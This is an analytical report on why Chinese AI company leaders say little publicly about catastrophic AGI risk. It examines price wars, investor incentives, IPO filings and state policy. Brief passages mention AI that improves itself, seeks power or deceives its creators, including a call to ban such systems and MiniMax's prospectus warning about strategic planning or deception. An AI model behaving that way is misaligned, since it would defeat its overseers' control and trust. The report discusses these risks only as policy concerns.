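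Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist, closed the event with its longest discussion of danger. He said people fear that AI will become a new kind of subject alongside humanity, and that they fear conscious machines most. He told the company people there that they "may not need to think that far ahead" and could concentrate on machines that act usefully and, in time, bear responsibility. He also asked them to consider alignment and governance, and he wanted entrepreneurs to share the responsibility for governing AI. But anyone who accepts this division of labour, in which founders need not yet concern themselves with the most frightening possibility, would not expect a chief executive to issue warnings.

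Other speakers described developments that many safety researchers consider dangerous, but did not call them dangerous themselves. Yao said that Anthropic's model, Claude, had written 95 per cent of the code for its own project, which he considered a gradual form of self-improvement that had already begun. Yang Qiang, a professor in Hong Kong, expected agents to eventually set their own goals and plans, and thought they would then be "truly intelligent".

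A single summit is limited evidence. AGI-Next's organisers wanted to discuss technical progress, and speakers at an American industry event might also spend most of their time on products. But the speakers at AGI-Next did discuss self-improving AI at length in public while hardly mentioning loss of control.

### How seriously they take it

In early 2025 a ChinaTalk contributor wrote a dialogue in which a Believer and a Skeptic debate whether China is racing to develop AGI. By its demanding standard, taking AGI seriously means expecting AI to surpass people at practically all relevant mental work within years rather than decades. The Believer relies on the founders' own words. The Skeptic cites Robin Li's doubts and the start-up 01.AI's retreat from building foundation models.

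The Skeptic also compares company spending. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024. The Believer blames American export controls for China's lack of huge computing clusters. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among many small clusters, which investors convinced that AGI was near would not have allowed.

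The writer judges that the Skeptic has the stronger case, especially on government policy, but accepts that Liang and Yang dream of AGI while officials want practical gains. Chan agrees that company leaders openly pursue AGI and that Beijing does not focus on it. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) makes a similar argument about the state, and most of the influential policy advisers The Wire China describes doubt that AGI is imminent.

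Chan also notices that Chinese company leaders do not predict AGI as soon as some leaders of American companies do. In February 2026, for example, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A founder who thinks AGI is far off can sincerely pursue it and see no reason to raise the alarm now.

Afra Wang describes a "faith gap", in which Chinese technologists constantly use the word AGI but mostly do not believe in it. In *Topology of "China AI"*, her interview with an engineer at one of China's largest technology companies, she suggests that founders use the word because it brings them prestige and government subsidies. The engineer, whom she calls H, agreed. He named Liang as perhaps the only person in the industry who was genuinely committed to AGI.

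H cited DeepSeek's engineering as evidence. He said Liang is certain that AGI must be "sparse", meaning that, like the human brain, it uses little energy for each thought. DeepSeek therefore builds models from many specialised parts and runs only a few at a time. This is better evidence of belief than a slogan, because the belief affects costly technical choices. But H was one anonymous engineer judging his competitors, and he was agreeing with an idea his interviewer had just suggested.

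Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has similarly said that most company people who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise funds and attract attention. He has reasons to belittle them, since his institute is pursuing a different route to AGI through a simulated child called Tong Tong. The article also says that companies often have no agreed definition of AGI, so an executive's statement about it may be only a personal opinion.

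The term "AGI" has also become a joke within the industry. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that is openly "all about bubbles". ByteDance and Zhipu were among the companies that sent flowers when it opened.

What executives mean by AGI matters as much as whether they believe in it. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects the impressions of contributors from the Asia Society, an American institution, who attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Alvin Graylin found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and consider it one long-term goal among several. Tang had used similar language at AGI-Next, where he said that AI would have an occupation once it could complete long tasks.

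Someone who thinks of AGI as a capable worker will naturally worry about jobs but has no particular reason to worry about extinction. This cannot explain why Wu left out the danger, because he described, much as an American would, a superintelligence that surpasses people and rebuilds itself.

### Signatures and warnings

Zhang Peng remains the clearest exception to Chinese technology executives' silence on AGI risk. In March 2024 he signed the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose signatories asked for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. Eighteen months later, Wu presented self-improving AI as the goal.

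Tang signed the statement from the next dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024. It described AI safety as a "global public good" and called on countries to prepare together for AI emergencies. No founder or chief executive of the other eight companies signed either document. However, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Tian Tian, the chief executive of a smaller company called RealAI, signed in Beijing.

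Zhipu's heads may be different because the company began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University, where Tang is still a professor. Scientists also organised the dialogues, and signing a group statement alongside Turing Award winners is easier than issuing a warning alone. In Beijing the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, so Zhang had little reason to fear that he had offended the government. His signature shows that a Chinese chief executive could warn of catastrophe in the right setting, but not that he could safely do so on his own.

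Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave a different kind of warning at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. He said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but expected its effect on society to be negative. Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* reports that he expected AI to threaten jobs within a decade and wanted technology companies to be society's "defender". He was the first person from DeepSeek to speak publicly since Liang met Xi Jinping in February. Chan calls such a warning rare.

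Chen was talking about employment. Gizmodo's writer presents his remarks as concern about a disaster for humanity and compares them with American warnings about the end of the world, but they are closer to Li's admission that AI will reduce employment in the near term. The writer also thinks Chen sounded more like someone repeating the party line than a businessman boasting about his product. If so, his speech is weak evidence of what DeepSeek's leaders would volunteer.

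The companies' safety work also gives little sign that their leaders are privately alarmed. Graylin reports that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with regulations, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving laboratories less computing power for testing.

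Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw Chinese thinking about safety change markedly in a year. His main examples were universities, standards bodies and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, so he and Graylin can both be right. Both rely largely on private conversations with unnamed people.

### Does commerce crowd out talk of AGI?

The heads of five of the nine companies (DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba) have made AGI their stated goal. If business culture explained executives' silence about AGI's dangers, they would be just as quiet about its promise. Li does fit that prediction but is not representative.

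The explanation fits better if it claims only that commerce encourages hopeful talk about AGI and discourages frightening talk. In his speech, for example, Wu described superintelligence as a source of enormous demand for the cloud services his company sells. This narrower version holds even if the founders do not believe what they say about AGI, as Afra Wang suspects, because people who use the word to attract money have no reason to bring up its dangers.

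But American executives also need money, and they do issue warnings. A Gizmodo article recalls Sam Altman's remark that AI would probably end the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies", and describes such talk as a way of hyping future investment. If a warning can advertise how powerful a product is, the profit motive alone does not explain why Chinese founders avoid giving one. The commercial explanation also needs evidence that warnings are worse for business in China than in the United States.

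DeepSeek is the hardest case for the application-first explanation. Graylin says the company has no conventional business model and depends on the expectation that the state will underwrite its success. Liang is therefore under less pressure to sell than his rivals, and H considered him the most committed to AGI, yet he has not publicly warned of catastrophe either. DeepSeek is also partly state-owned, according to Graylin, which gives Liang more reason than most founders to consider how officials would receive a warning.

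## Does price competition leave companies little room to talk about long-term risk?

One version of the commercial explanation starts from Robin Li's point that competition between similar models pushes prices down towards running costs. On this account, profit margins shrink, and managers concentrate on gaining users and revenue to make up the difference. In public they speak mainly to customers, who do not want to hear that the product could be dangerous.

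We can check each link in this argument separately. If the models really are similar, their abilities should be close and customers should switch easily. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to run the model, is better evidence that companies sell near cost than low prices are, because costs may have fallen too. If managers are preoccupied with users, their companies should spend heavily on attracting them and drop research that will not make money soon. To test whether commercial pressure affects what executives say publicly, we need to compare companies with each other or over time. Executives under the heaviest price pressure should warn least about long-term risk.

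### The cuts of May 2024

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant, released its V2 model in May 2024 and soon charged $0.14 per million input tokens, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Prices Tumble*. Zhipu and ByteDance also cut prices that month. In a July interview that MR Online published in English, Liang Wenfeng said he had worked out his costs, set a price accordingly and been "very surprised" by the reaction. The table shows the prices that followed, using figures from Lim's *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024), KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* and Pandaily's *Baidu Announces Two Main Large Models Will Be Available for Free*. Where companies charged different rates for input and output, it gives the input price.

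| Date | Model | Old price, yuan per million tokens | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | ByteDance, Doubao Pro | newly priced | 0.8 |
| 21 May | Alibaba, Qwen-Long | 20 | 0.5 |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, Ernie Speed | 4 | free |
| 21 May, four hours later | Baidu, Ernie Lite | 3 | free |

ByteDance claimed its price was 99 per cent below the industry average. Tencent and iFlytek, a speech-technology company, soon made their smallest models free as well, and Tencent cut the price of its best one by 70 per cent, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*. Lim points out that Chinese companies often compete by cutting prices, and that online shops, cloud providers and electric-car makers were all in price wars at the time.

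Suppose a law firm feeds Qwen-Long 5 million tokens of documents every day. It would have paid 100 yuan a day, or 36,500 yuan a year, before the price cut, and 2.50 yuan a day, or about 910 yuan a year, afterwards.

For Alibaba, the same cut means it has to sell 40 times as many tokens to keep its revenue level. The effect on profit can be greater. If processing a million tokens cost Alibaba 0.40 yuan (an invented figure), its profit on them would fall from 19.60 yuan to 0.10, and it would need 196 times the usage to make the same profit. A company in that position has good reason to put usage ahead of almost everything else.

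### What has happened to prices since

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, according to Outlook Business' *China's AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*. Fortune (2025) reported that R1 and a cheap ByteDance release made the price war fiercer. In February, Baidu announced that its chatbot, Ernie Bot, would be free, citing lower running costs. A year earlier, it had charged 59.90 yuan a month for the best version.

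Prices rose early in 2026 and then fell. In late May DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 per cent (*Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves*, Global Times, 2026), and Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99 per cent. In June MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba offered its newest model at half price during a shopping festival. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) quotes Bank of America analysts who saw "limited capability gaps" between the Chinese companies.

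Customers seem to switch easily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, requests to Zhipu more than doubled in one week of October 2026, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). Chinese models took about 48 per cent of requests that week, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together took 40.3 per cent. But OpenRouter's users already shop around, and its figures leave out customers who buy directly from a company.

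In contrast to the announcements, the average Chinese token price nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, after adjusting for different billing methods, according to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) also reports the institute's estimate that daily use reached about 500 trillion tokens in June, nearly four times the December figure.

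Both trends can occur at once. The institute attributes the rise to business customers moving to flagship models, which need far more computing power than the light models of the earlier price war, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. For example, if a light model costs 2 yuan and a flagship costs 20, customers who send 90% of their tokens to the light model pay 3.8 yuan on average. If both prices halve but customers send 80% of their tokens to the flagship, the average rises to 8.2 yuan.

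Not every Chinese company sells cheaply either. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its Kimi K3 model, more than the $2 and $10 Anthropic charges for Claude Sonnet 5. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), adapted from a LatePost article, reports that DeepSeek and Xiaomi base their prices on their costs, while most others set prices according to how their models rank. By late 2026, then, only part of the market consisted of identical products competing on price alone.

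### Do low prices mean thin margins?

DeepSeek, the company most associated with low prices, appears to have high margins. Liang told investors in May 2026 that income from the API, the connection through which customers' software uses a model, should repay the cost of the equipment within ten months. For example, servers that cost 60 million yuan and last five years lose 1 million yuan of value a month, but they must bring in 6 million a month to repay their cost in ten months. Subtracting the lost value leaves 5 million a month, a gross margin of about 83 per cent. Zhou does the same calculation and adds that The Information, citing unnamed sources, put DeepSeek's actual API margin at 82.9 per cent for the first seven months of 2026.

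An unnamed industry insider told Global Times in June that DeepSeek's prices were approaching its electricity costs. That can hardly be true of the whole business if the margin is close to 83 per cent. The insider may have meant the price of cached input (text the system has already processed and can reuse), which is 0.025 yuan per million tokens. The 83 per cent figure is more believable because it agrees with Liang's rule and with an analysis DeepSeek published in February 2025. But it leaves out research and salaries, so it does not show that the company makes a profit.

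Moonshot's margins look thinner, even at its higher prices. Openzeka, a distributor for the chip maker NVIDIA, tested how many tokens a server could process with K3. Zhou applies a retail rental price to the result and estimates that processing a million input tokens and a million output tokens costs about $17.70, against Moonshot's list price of $18. This is only a rough indication, because Moonshot's real costs must differ from a retail rental price. Fuli Luo, who leads Xiaomi's language-model team, warned her peers "against racing to the bottom on pricing", according to The Wire China, though Xiaomi made some of the deepest price cuts of the year. The Wire China also describes an Alibaba coding subscription so cheap that each day's limited batch sells out within minutes.

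Liang himself believes a version of this argument. He told investors that China has "far too many" companies building foundation models, that the gaps between them are too small for windfall profits, and that some may stop when they discover this. He expected three or four to remain in real competition. These remarks come from a leaked transcript that Liang has not confirmed, translated by The Low Down, a newsletter on Asia's digital economy. If he is right, thin margins will hurt the less efficient companies most and the price leader least.

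### Milk tea and electric cars

Before the Lunar New Year of February 2026, companies paid people to try their chatbots. Alibaba promised 3 billion yuan ($431 million) in incentives for users of its Qwen app, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). The Information reported that ByteDance offered users of its Doubao chatbot cash gifts of up to 8,888 yuan and 100,000 prizes, including electric cars and humanoid robots. Alibaba gave each user a 25-yuan voucher, enough for a coffee or a bowl of noodles.

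Alibaba wanted to get people used to buying things through a chatbot. According to an AI-generated summary in Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), more than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features during the campaign. But one man told Michigan Public (2026) that he got a free milk tea and never used the app again.

The government objected to some of this. Officials use the word "involution" (*neijuan*) for competition so intense that it wears companies out without benefiting any of them. In a campaign against it that began in 2025, they called on industries from electric vehicles to AI to compete on quality instead of price, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks. *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) reports that on 13 February 2026 the market regulator summoned seven companies, including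 Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance's Douyin, and told them to avoid cutthroat competition. The law firm CMS thinks the meeting may have been about the AI giveaways, but the regulator's concern was promotions in general.

Companies nevertheless made their deepest price cuts of the year in May and June, so the campaign had not ended price competition in AI. Zhang and Song oppose ending it, arguing that protecting companies' margins will encourage collusion rather than innovation.

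The giveaways are the clearest evidence that company heads watch user numbers closely, but they do not show that this attention drives out longer-term thinking. Only five months before Alibaba handed out noodle vouchers, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech about superintelligence that redesigns itself.

### Do price wars push companies out of frontier research?

If price pressure narrows what executives think about, we would expect some companies to stop building frontier models and sell products instead. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, retreated from foundation models. A founder who gives up building such models has fewer occasions to talk about AGI, but he also risks less by calling other companies' models dangerous. His silence after a retreat would tell us little, and one company is too few to show a pattern.

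Several of the bigger companies have put less emphasis on short-term commercialisation. Tang Jie told Zhipu's staff in July 2026 to put AGI ahead of it. Liang considered closing DeepSeek's consumer products in 2025 because the company put so little effort into them, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He kept them because their users were loyal. He also argued that better models undermine competitors who have built on older ones, so pausing research to improve products would be the riskier choice.

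Chinese AI leaders were having the same argument before the price war. On a Beijing panel in March 2024, Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, said that small specialised models could match large ones on narrow tasks at a lower cost. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, replied that ChatGPT had killed off all kinds of translation software, and that some companies went bankrupt each time OpenAI added a feature. The anonymous contributor Bit Wise (2024) translated the discussion in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* If Zhang is right, fierce competition gives companies a reason to keep thinking about more powerful models.

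### Why give a model away?

Many Chinese companies release open-weight models. Li Hang told the same panel that whether a company does so depends on its market position. He said the leader and a close second that hopes to overtake it will keep their models closed, while the third or fourth may open theirs to gain an advantage. This fits Baidu's history fairly well, since Robin Li defended closed models while Baidu still claimed to lead and released open ones after it fell behind.

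DeepSeek earns nothing when other companies run its model on their own machines. But releasing the model for free makes it better known, and many customers would rather pay DeepSeek for access than buy and manage servers. Liang told investors that he did not fear rivals who host his models, and that DeepSeek would not publish a weaker version and keep a stronger one for itself. According to the news site ifeng, a company of DeepSeek's size is ideally placed to give its work away, because small start-ups lack the resources for frontier research and large companies are badly organised for it.

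The strategy has won foreign customers. Chinese models' share of American companies' usage on OpenRouter rose from under 10 per cent to 63 per cent in the year to July 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. Flo Crivello, founder of the American start-up Lindy AI, told Bloomberg that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek had cut his company's running costs by 90 per cent.

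Publishing model weights could make it awkward for executives to talk about danger. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it or add safeguards after discovering a problem, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. A chief executive who said that his next model might cause a catastrophe would have to explain why he still planned to publish its weights.

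A founder who warned about his own model would also strengthen the case for restrictions in both Beijing and Washington. Chinese officials have talked with Alibaba and other companies about restricting foreign access to the strongest models, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, although the talks were at an early stage. Semafor reported that the United States has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

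Still, some people combine support for openness with warnings. Zhang Hongjiang told the 2024 panel that open models are easier to check, and in the same discussion he suggested spending 10 or 15 per cent of AI research budgets on safety because the technology "may also lead to human extinction". Tang argued in an internal memo of July 2026 that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and that safety was now "the fundamental prerequisite" for a technology powerful enough to alter civilisation. Companies with closed models don't face this awkwardness, yet Robin Li said as little about loss of control when he defended closed models as he did later. Open release may make founders more reluctant to discuss risk, but Li's case suggests it is not the main cause.

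### No time to talk, or a reason not to?

Price competition might leave executives too little time to think about long-term risks, or it might give them a commercial reason to keep quiet about risks they have considered. Only a lack of time would also keep them from talking about AGI's potential benefits.

DeepSeek is strong evidence against the claim that executives have no time. Its researchers rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their working hours, according to ChinaTalk. Liang spent much of a four-hour meeting on AGI and explained that each DeepSeek model should help to build the next one. ChinaTalk, which read the leaked minutes, reports that the dangers of AGI "never come up" and suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about the consequences of the race. He was also raising money at the time, which gave him a commercial reason not to mention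 the dangers, and the minutes don't show which reason mattered more.

Zhipu's record supports the same conclusion. The company was among the first to cut prices in May 2024, and four months later Tang signed the Venice statement on AI safety. By July 2026 he had written his staff a memo about safety and civilisation. He evidently had time to think about the subject, so lack of time cannot explain why he kept the memo inside the company.

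American companies have also cut prices while their leaders warned of catastrophe. OpenAI halved the price of its main model in May 2024. In the summer of 2026 it cut the price of one model by 80 per cent and another by 20 per cent, and Anthropic dropped a planned price rise (Liu, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, 2026). Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model (Ars Technica, *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground*, 2026). Both companies called for a slowdown in AI development in 2026.

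The comparison is an imperfect test of the price explanation, because American companies started from much higher prices. The Chinese institute's report put the average for typical overseas models at 117.8 yuan, nearly nine times the Chinese figure. A company that charges a premium can present caution as part of what customers are paying for more easily than one that sells the cheapest tokens, for which safety work adds to costs and a warning may send customers to a rival with a similar model. This would give Chinese executives a stronger commercial reason for silence than American ones, but there is little evidence that customers leave a company because its chief executive has warned about AI.

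## What do investors reward Chinese AI companies for saying?

Chinese AI founders have to please investors as well as customers. Zhipu and MiniMax both spend far more on research than they earn, so their founders may avoid subjects that put investors off. If this explains why they say little about AGI risk, we would expect investors to prefer talk of revenue to talk of AGI, or at least to penalise founders who mention catastrophe. When both companies listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, they had to publish their accounts and describe their risks, so we can compare what they told investors with what their founders say elsewhere.

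### Where the money comes from

Zhipu raised more than 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds before it listed, according to its prospectus. Its backers included the food-delivery company Meituan and Alibaba's affiliate Ant. Two state-backed funds from Hangzhou took an interest when it raised another billion yuan in March 2025, according to DIGITIMES. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* puts Alibaba's stake in MiniMax at 13.7 per cent, the games company miHoYo's at 6.4 per cent and Tencent's at 2.6 per cent. MiniMax therefore depends partly on companies that sell rival models.

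Zhipu's early investors also held redemption rights, which let them demand their money back. Because Zhipu might have had to repay them, it recorded their investments as a liability, which grew every year. That growth added 469 million yuan to its 2024 loss, about a sixth of the total. By June 2025 Zhipu's liabilities exceeded its assets by 6.15 billion yuan, largely because of these investments. The rights were due to end when the company listed, so its founders had a strong reason to list soon and to show the public rising sales. Zhipu's accounts do not show how many other Chinese start-ups operate under such terms.

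American policy also encouraged an early listing. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to the companies named. An investment rule that took effect the same month bars Americans from buying Zhipu's shares privately but lets them buy once the shares trade on an exchange. A commentary on Stockopedia links both companies' unusually early listings to the harm US-China tension has done to venture funding.

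Investors in Chinese start-ups have few ways to sell their shares. Graylin and colleagues report that unprofitable companies can list on Shanghai's STAR Market, but at valuations well below those of foreign equivalents, and that Beijing is reluctant to let its leading companies list abroad. Central and local governments want to own shares in start-ups, but founders who hope to expand overseas often resist because state ownership can put them at a disadvantage there.

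Hong Kong has special listing rules for technology companies that cannot meet its ordinary financial tests, and both Zhipu and MiniMax used them. Zhipu still had to explain how it would become profitable, and it said it would increase revenue and run more efficiently. The way these companies raise money therefore pushes them to talk about revenue, but this doesn't mean investors want them to stop talking about AGI.

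### What the companies promised

The accounts show how far research spending runs ahead of sales.

| Company and period | Revenue | Research spending | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2023 (million yuan) | 124.5 | 528.9 | 788.0 |
| Zhipu, 2024 (million yuan) | 312.4 | 2,195.4 | 2,958.0 |
| Zhipu, 2025 (million yuan) | 724.3 | 3,180.4 | 4,718.2 |
| MiniMax, 2023 (million dollars) | 3.5 | 70.0 | 269.2 |
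| MiniMax, 2024 (million dollars) | 30.5 | 189.0 | 465.2 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 (million dollars) | 53.4 | 180.3 | 512.0 |

Zhipu spent 4.4 yuan on research for every yuan it earned in 2025, and MiniMax spent $3.40 for every dollar it earned in the first nine months of that year. Both told investors that they would also spend most of the proceeds of their share offerings on research. Zhipu planned to spend 70 per cent (China Daily, 2026) and MiniMax about 90 per cent (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). An investor who wanted Chinese companies to stop trying to build better models and concentrate on applications would have had little reason to buy shares in either company.

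Zhipu's shares rose by more than 13 per cent on their first day of trading, 8 January, and the Hong Kong public applied for over a thousand times the number of shares offered to them. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because Zhipu set aside only 5 per cent of the offering for the Hong Kong public and offered the rest to international investors.

Zhipu mentions AGI prominently in its prospectus. It traces its founding in 2019 to the "bold idea" of pursuing AGI in China and sets out five stages in the development of large models. It says it has built models for the first three stages but cannot guarantee that it will reach the last two, which it calls self-perception and consciousness.

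Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, uses more modest language in interviews. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* describes a common view that AI counts as AGI once it matches average human performance across a wide range of abilities. A company can work backwards from this standard to decide what to build. The definition is close to the one Graylin heard from Chinese laboratories and does not involve consciousness.

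MiniMax says it aims to build AI that can perform the full range of human intellectual tasks, which is AGI under most definitions. It presents itself mainly through products such as chatbots, a video generator and the companion app Talkie, whereas Zhipu sells access to its models. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* counts 96 uses of "MaaS" (model-as-a-service) in Zhipu's prospectus and sums up both companies' use of the term AGI as "AGI is what you want it to be".

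Zhipu came to market valued at $6.6 billion and MiniMax at up to $6.5 billion, although Zhipu sells models to institutions and MiniMax sells apps to consumers. Investors evidently did not insist on either approach. Both companies mentioned human-level AI, so the comparison doesn't show what investors would have paid for a company that never did.

### AGI as a sales forecast

Zhipu did not tone down its language after it listed. On the day of the listing, its chief scientist, Tang Jie, announced a new unit called X-Lab to explore new model architectures in line with the company's AGI plans, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI foundation* (2026). The first results it reported to its new shareholders were even more explicit. In Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under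 Zhipu's legal name, the company calls itself a laboratory "driven by the faith in AGI" and gives a formula:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

Revenue is price multiplied by quantity. Zhipu argues that a company with a more capable model can charge more for each token, so the "upper bound of intelligence" stands for price. If a better model let Zhipu double its price while customers used five times as many tokens, its revenue would be ten times as large. As evidence for the theory, Zhipu told shareholders that it had raised the price of its coding subscription by 30 per cent in February 2026 and that demand still exceeded supply.

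The formula lets Zhipu talk about AGI and revenue together, as Eddie Wu had done, but it includes no term for harm. Later in the announcement, Zhipu predicts "digital engineers" that can plan for themselves and improve through "self-iteration". Zhipu expects these systems to increase token sales, though many safety researchers would see a danger in them.

### Which dangers they disclose

Both companies had to describe the risks of investing in them, and Zhipu lists a separate risk about AGI. It warns that if AGI proves impossible, or progress towards it stalls, the company's commercial gains may not justify the time and money it has spent.

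Zhipu also warns about misuse of AI, biased applications, data protection, competition and American sanctions. It does not mention loss of control in its warnings about research, products and operations, where that risk would naturally belong. The closest it comes is a warning that "premature usage" of AI might put customers off.

MiniMax went much further in its draft prospectus. It warned that advanced AI might pursue goals that conflict with the interests of users or society, that it might develop unexpected abilities such as "strategic planning or deception", and that competition could make these dangers worse. American warnings about loss of control rest on the same ideas, and MiniMax presented them to the public under its own name. But the harm the prospectus describes is to MiniMax, which could lose its reputation and its users' trust and face closer regulation. The prospectus doesn't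 mention human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

The passage is weak evidence of what the founder, Yan Junjie, believes. Companies list many risks in these documents, usually with lawyers' help, so Yan could have approved a paragraph on deceptive AI without being worried about it. The passage is better evidence about the other explanations, because it shows that at least one Chinese company knew the argument well enough to summarise it and thought it safe to publish in Hong Kong.

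MiniMax gives much more detail on risks that have already hurt its business. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued it in September 2025 over film characters generated by its video tool. The studios list about 500 registered films and can claim up to $150,000 for each, so MiniMax puts its worst case at $75 million, more than it had earned in the previous nine months. It also reports that Apple removed Talkie from the App Store in some countries for about two months, and it mentions lawsuits accusing other companies' chatbots of contributing to suicides. These disclosures would lead a manager to worry about copyright and teenagers well before runaway AI.

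### What disclosure rules require

In both documents, the companies list the risks they consider material, meaning those that could damage the business and cost shareholders money. By this standard, an AI catastrophe matters only through its effect on the company. A listed company would have to disclose a serious lawsuit, a regulator's order to withdraw a model, or an accident that drove customers away, but it would not have to estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone.

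The rules could lead a company to say more if its directors thought governments might halt the training of powerful models for fear of losing control of them. The halt itself would threaten revenue, so the directors would have reason to warn shareholders about it, without having to say whether they shared that fear.

Disclosure rules may make companies more open about danger in legal filings than in other settings. A company that has warned investors of a risk is better protected if the risk later materialises, while a chief executive gets no such protection from raising it in a speech. This could explain why MiniMax wrote about deceptive AI in a legal document. Zhipu now also publishes a sustainability report that covers science and technology ethics, information security and customer service, but a company can cover ethics in such a report without discussing catastrophe.

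### Did warnings cost Zhipu money?

Zhipu is a rough test of whether investors punish talk of danger, because its leaders signed two statements on AI risk while it was still raising private money. Zhang signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and Tang signed the Venice one in September. Zhipu raised $400 million in June 2024 and $411 million in December, according to Caproasia, a trade publication on wealth and investment. The billion-yuan investment that included the Hangzhou funds followed in March 2025. The signatures do not seem to have deterred private or state-backed investors.

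The weakness of this test is that the signatures attracted little attention, so some investors may not have known about them. Investors could react differently to a founder who repeatedly told television audiences that his product might end civilisation. But Zhang signed his statement as one of a group of scientists, and 21 months later his company's prospectus for investors did not mention the danger it described.

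In a July 2026 comparison of four AI companies for clients, the broker KGI (2026) says that Anthropic is renowned for reasoning, coding and "AI safety". It describes Zhipu by its technology, its links to Tsinghua and its focus on business customers. Concern about safety is therefore not always a handicap with investors, although Anthropic had the strongest finances of the four, and clients may care far more about that.

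### Rewards for ambition

Caproasia reports that investors valued Zhipu at about $119 billion by June 2026, after its shares had risen by more than 1,700 per cent. That was over a thousand times its 2025 revenue of roughly $104 million. A price that high reflects expectations about the future, but the valuation doesn't show whether buyers expected AGI, rapid growth in token sales, or simply a still higher share price. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Proposed Issue of A Shares and Listing on the Sci-Tech Board* set out plans to sell more shares through a second listing in Shanghai.

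Technology executives and investors warned in June that Chinese AI companies looked increasingly overvalued (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). At a summit in Shenzhen hosted by Hong Kong's stock exchange, Chi Zhang of Alibaba Cloud said that China was about 100 days behind the United States in model capability and had its greatest advantage in applications. Lixue Xia, who runs the computing company Infinigence AI, spoke instead of a race to AGI, in which energy, infrastructure and open-source models would drive China's growth. The concern about valuations, like Robin Li's later warning of a bubble, was that investors might lose money.

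Investors kept funding Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose founders have made AGI their stated purpose. In October 2026 NDTV Profit, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot had closed a funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion and that DeepSeek was close to completing a $12 billion raise. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has even considered closing its consumer products. Investors who wanted him to put applications first could have refused to invest.

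Moonshot's valuation is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's, because Moonshot also charges high prices for a model that customers want. Graylin and colleagues find that text models earn little in China and that growth comes mainly from abroad, so Moonshot's investors may be betting on foreign sales. Graylin argues that DeepSeek's investors are paying largely for its status as a national champion, so they have a reason to want Liang on good terms with the government. That makes commercial pressure hard to separate from political caution in his case.

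Investors generally do not discourage talk of AGI, and they have given a great deal of money to founders who talk about it constantly. There is little sign that they punish talk of its dangers either. They seem indifferent to the subject, and nobody seems to have asked Liang about it when he met investors in May 2026. That indifference may be enough to keep a founder quiet. If a warning does not help him with investors, even a slight worry about how officials or customers would react is a reason to stay silent.

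## What does the government's AI+ initiative ask of companies?

The government gives Chinese AI companies another reason to talk about products. Vivian Wang reported in The New York Times that Xi Jinping has said the industry should "prioritise practical application". The AI+ initiative backs that instruction with targets, contracts and loans.

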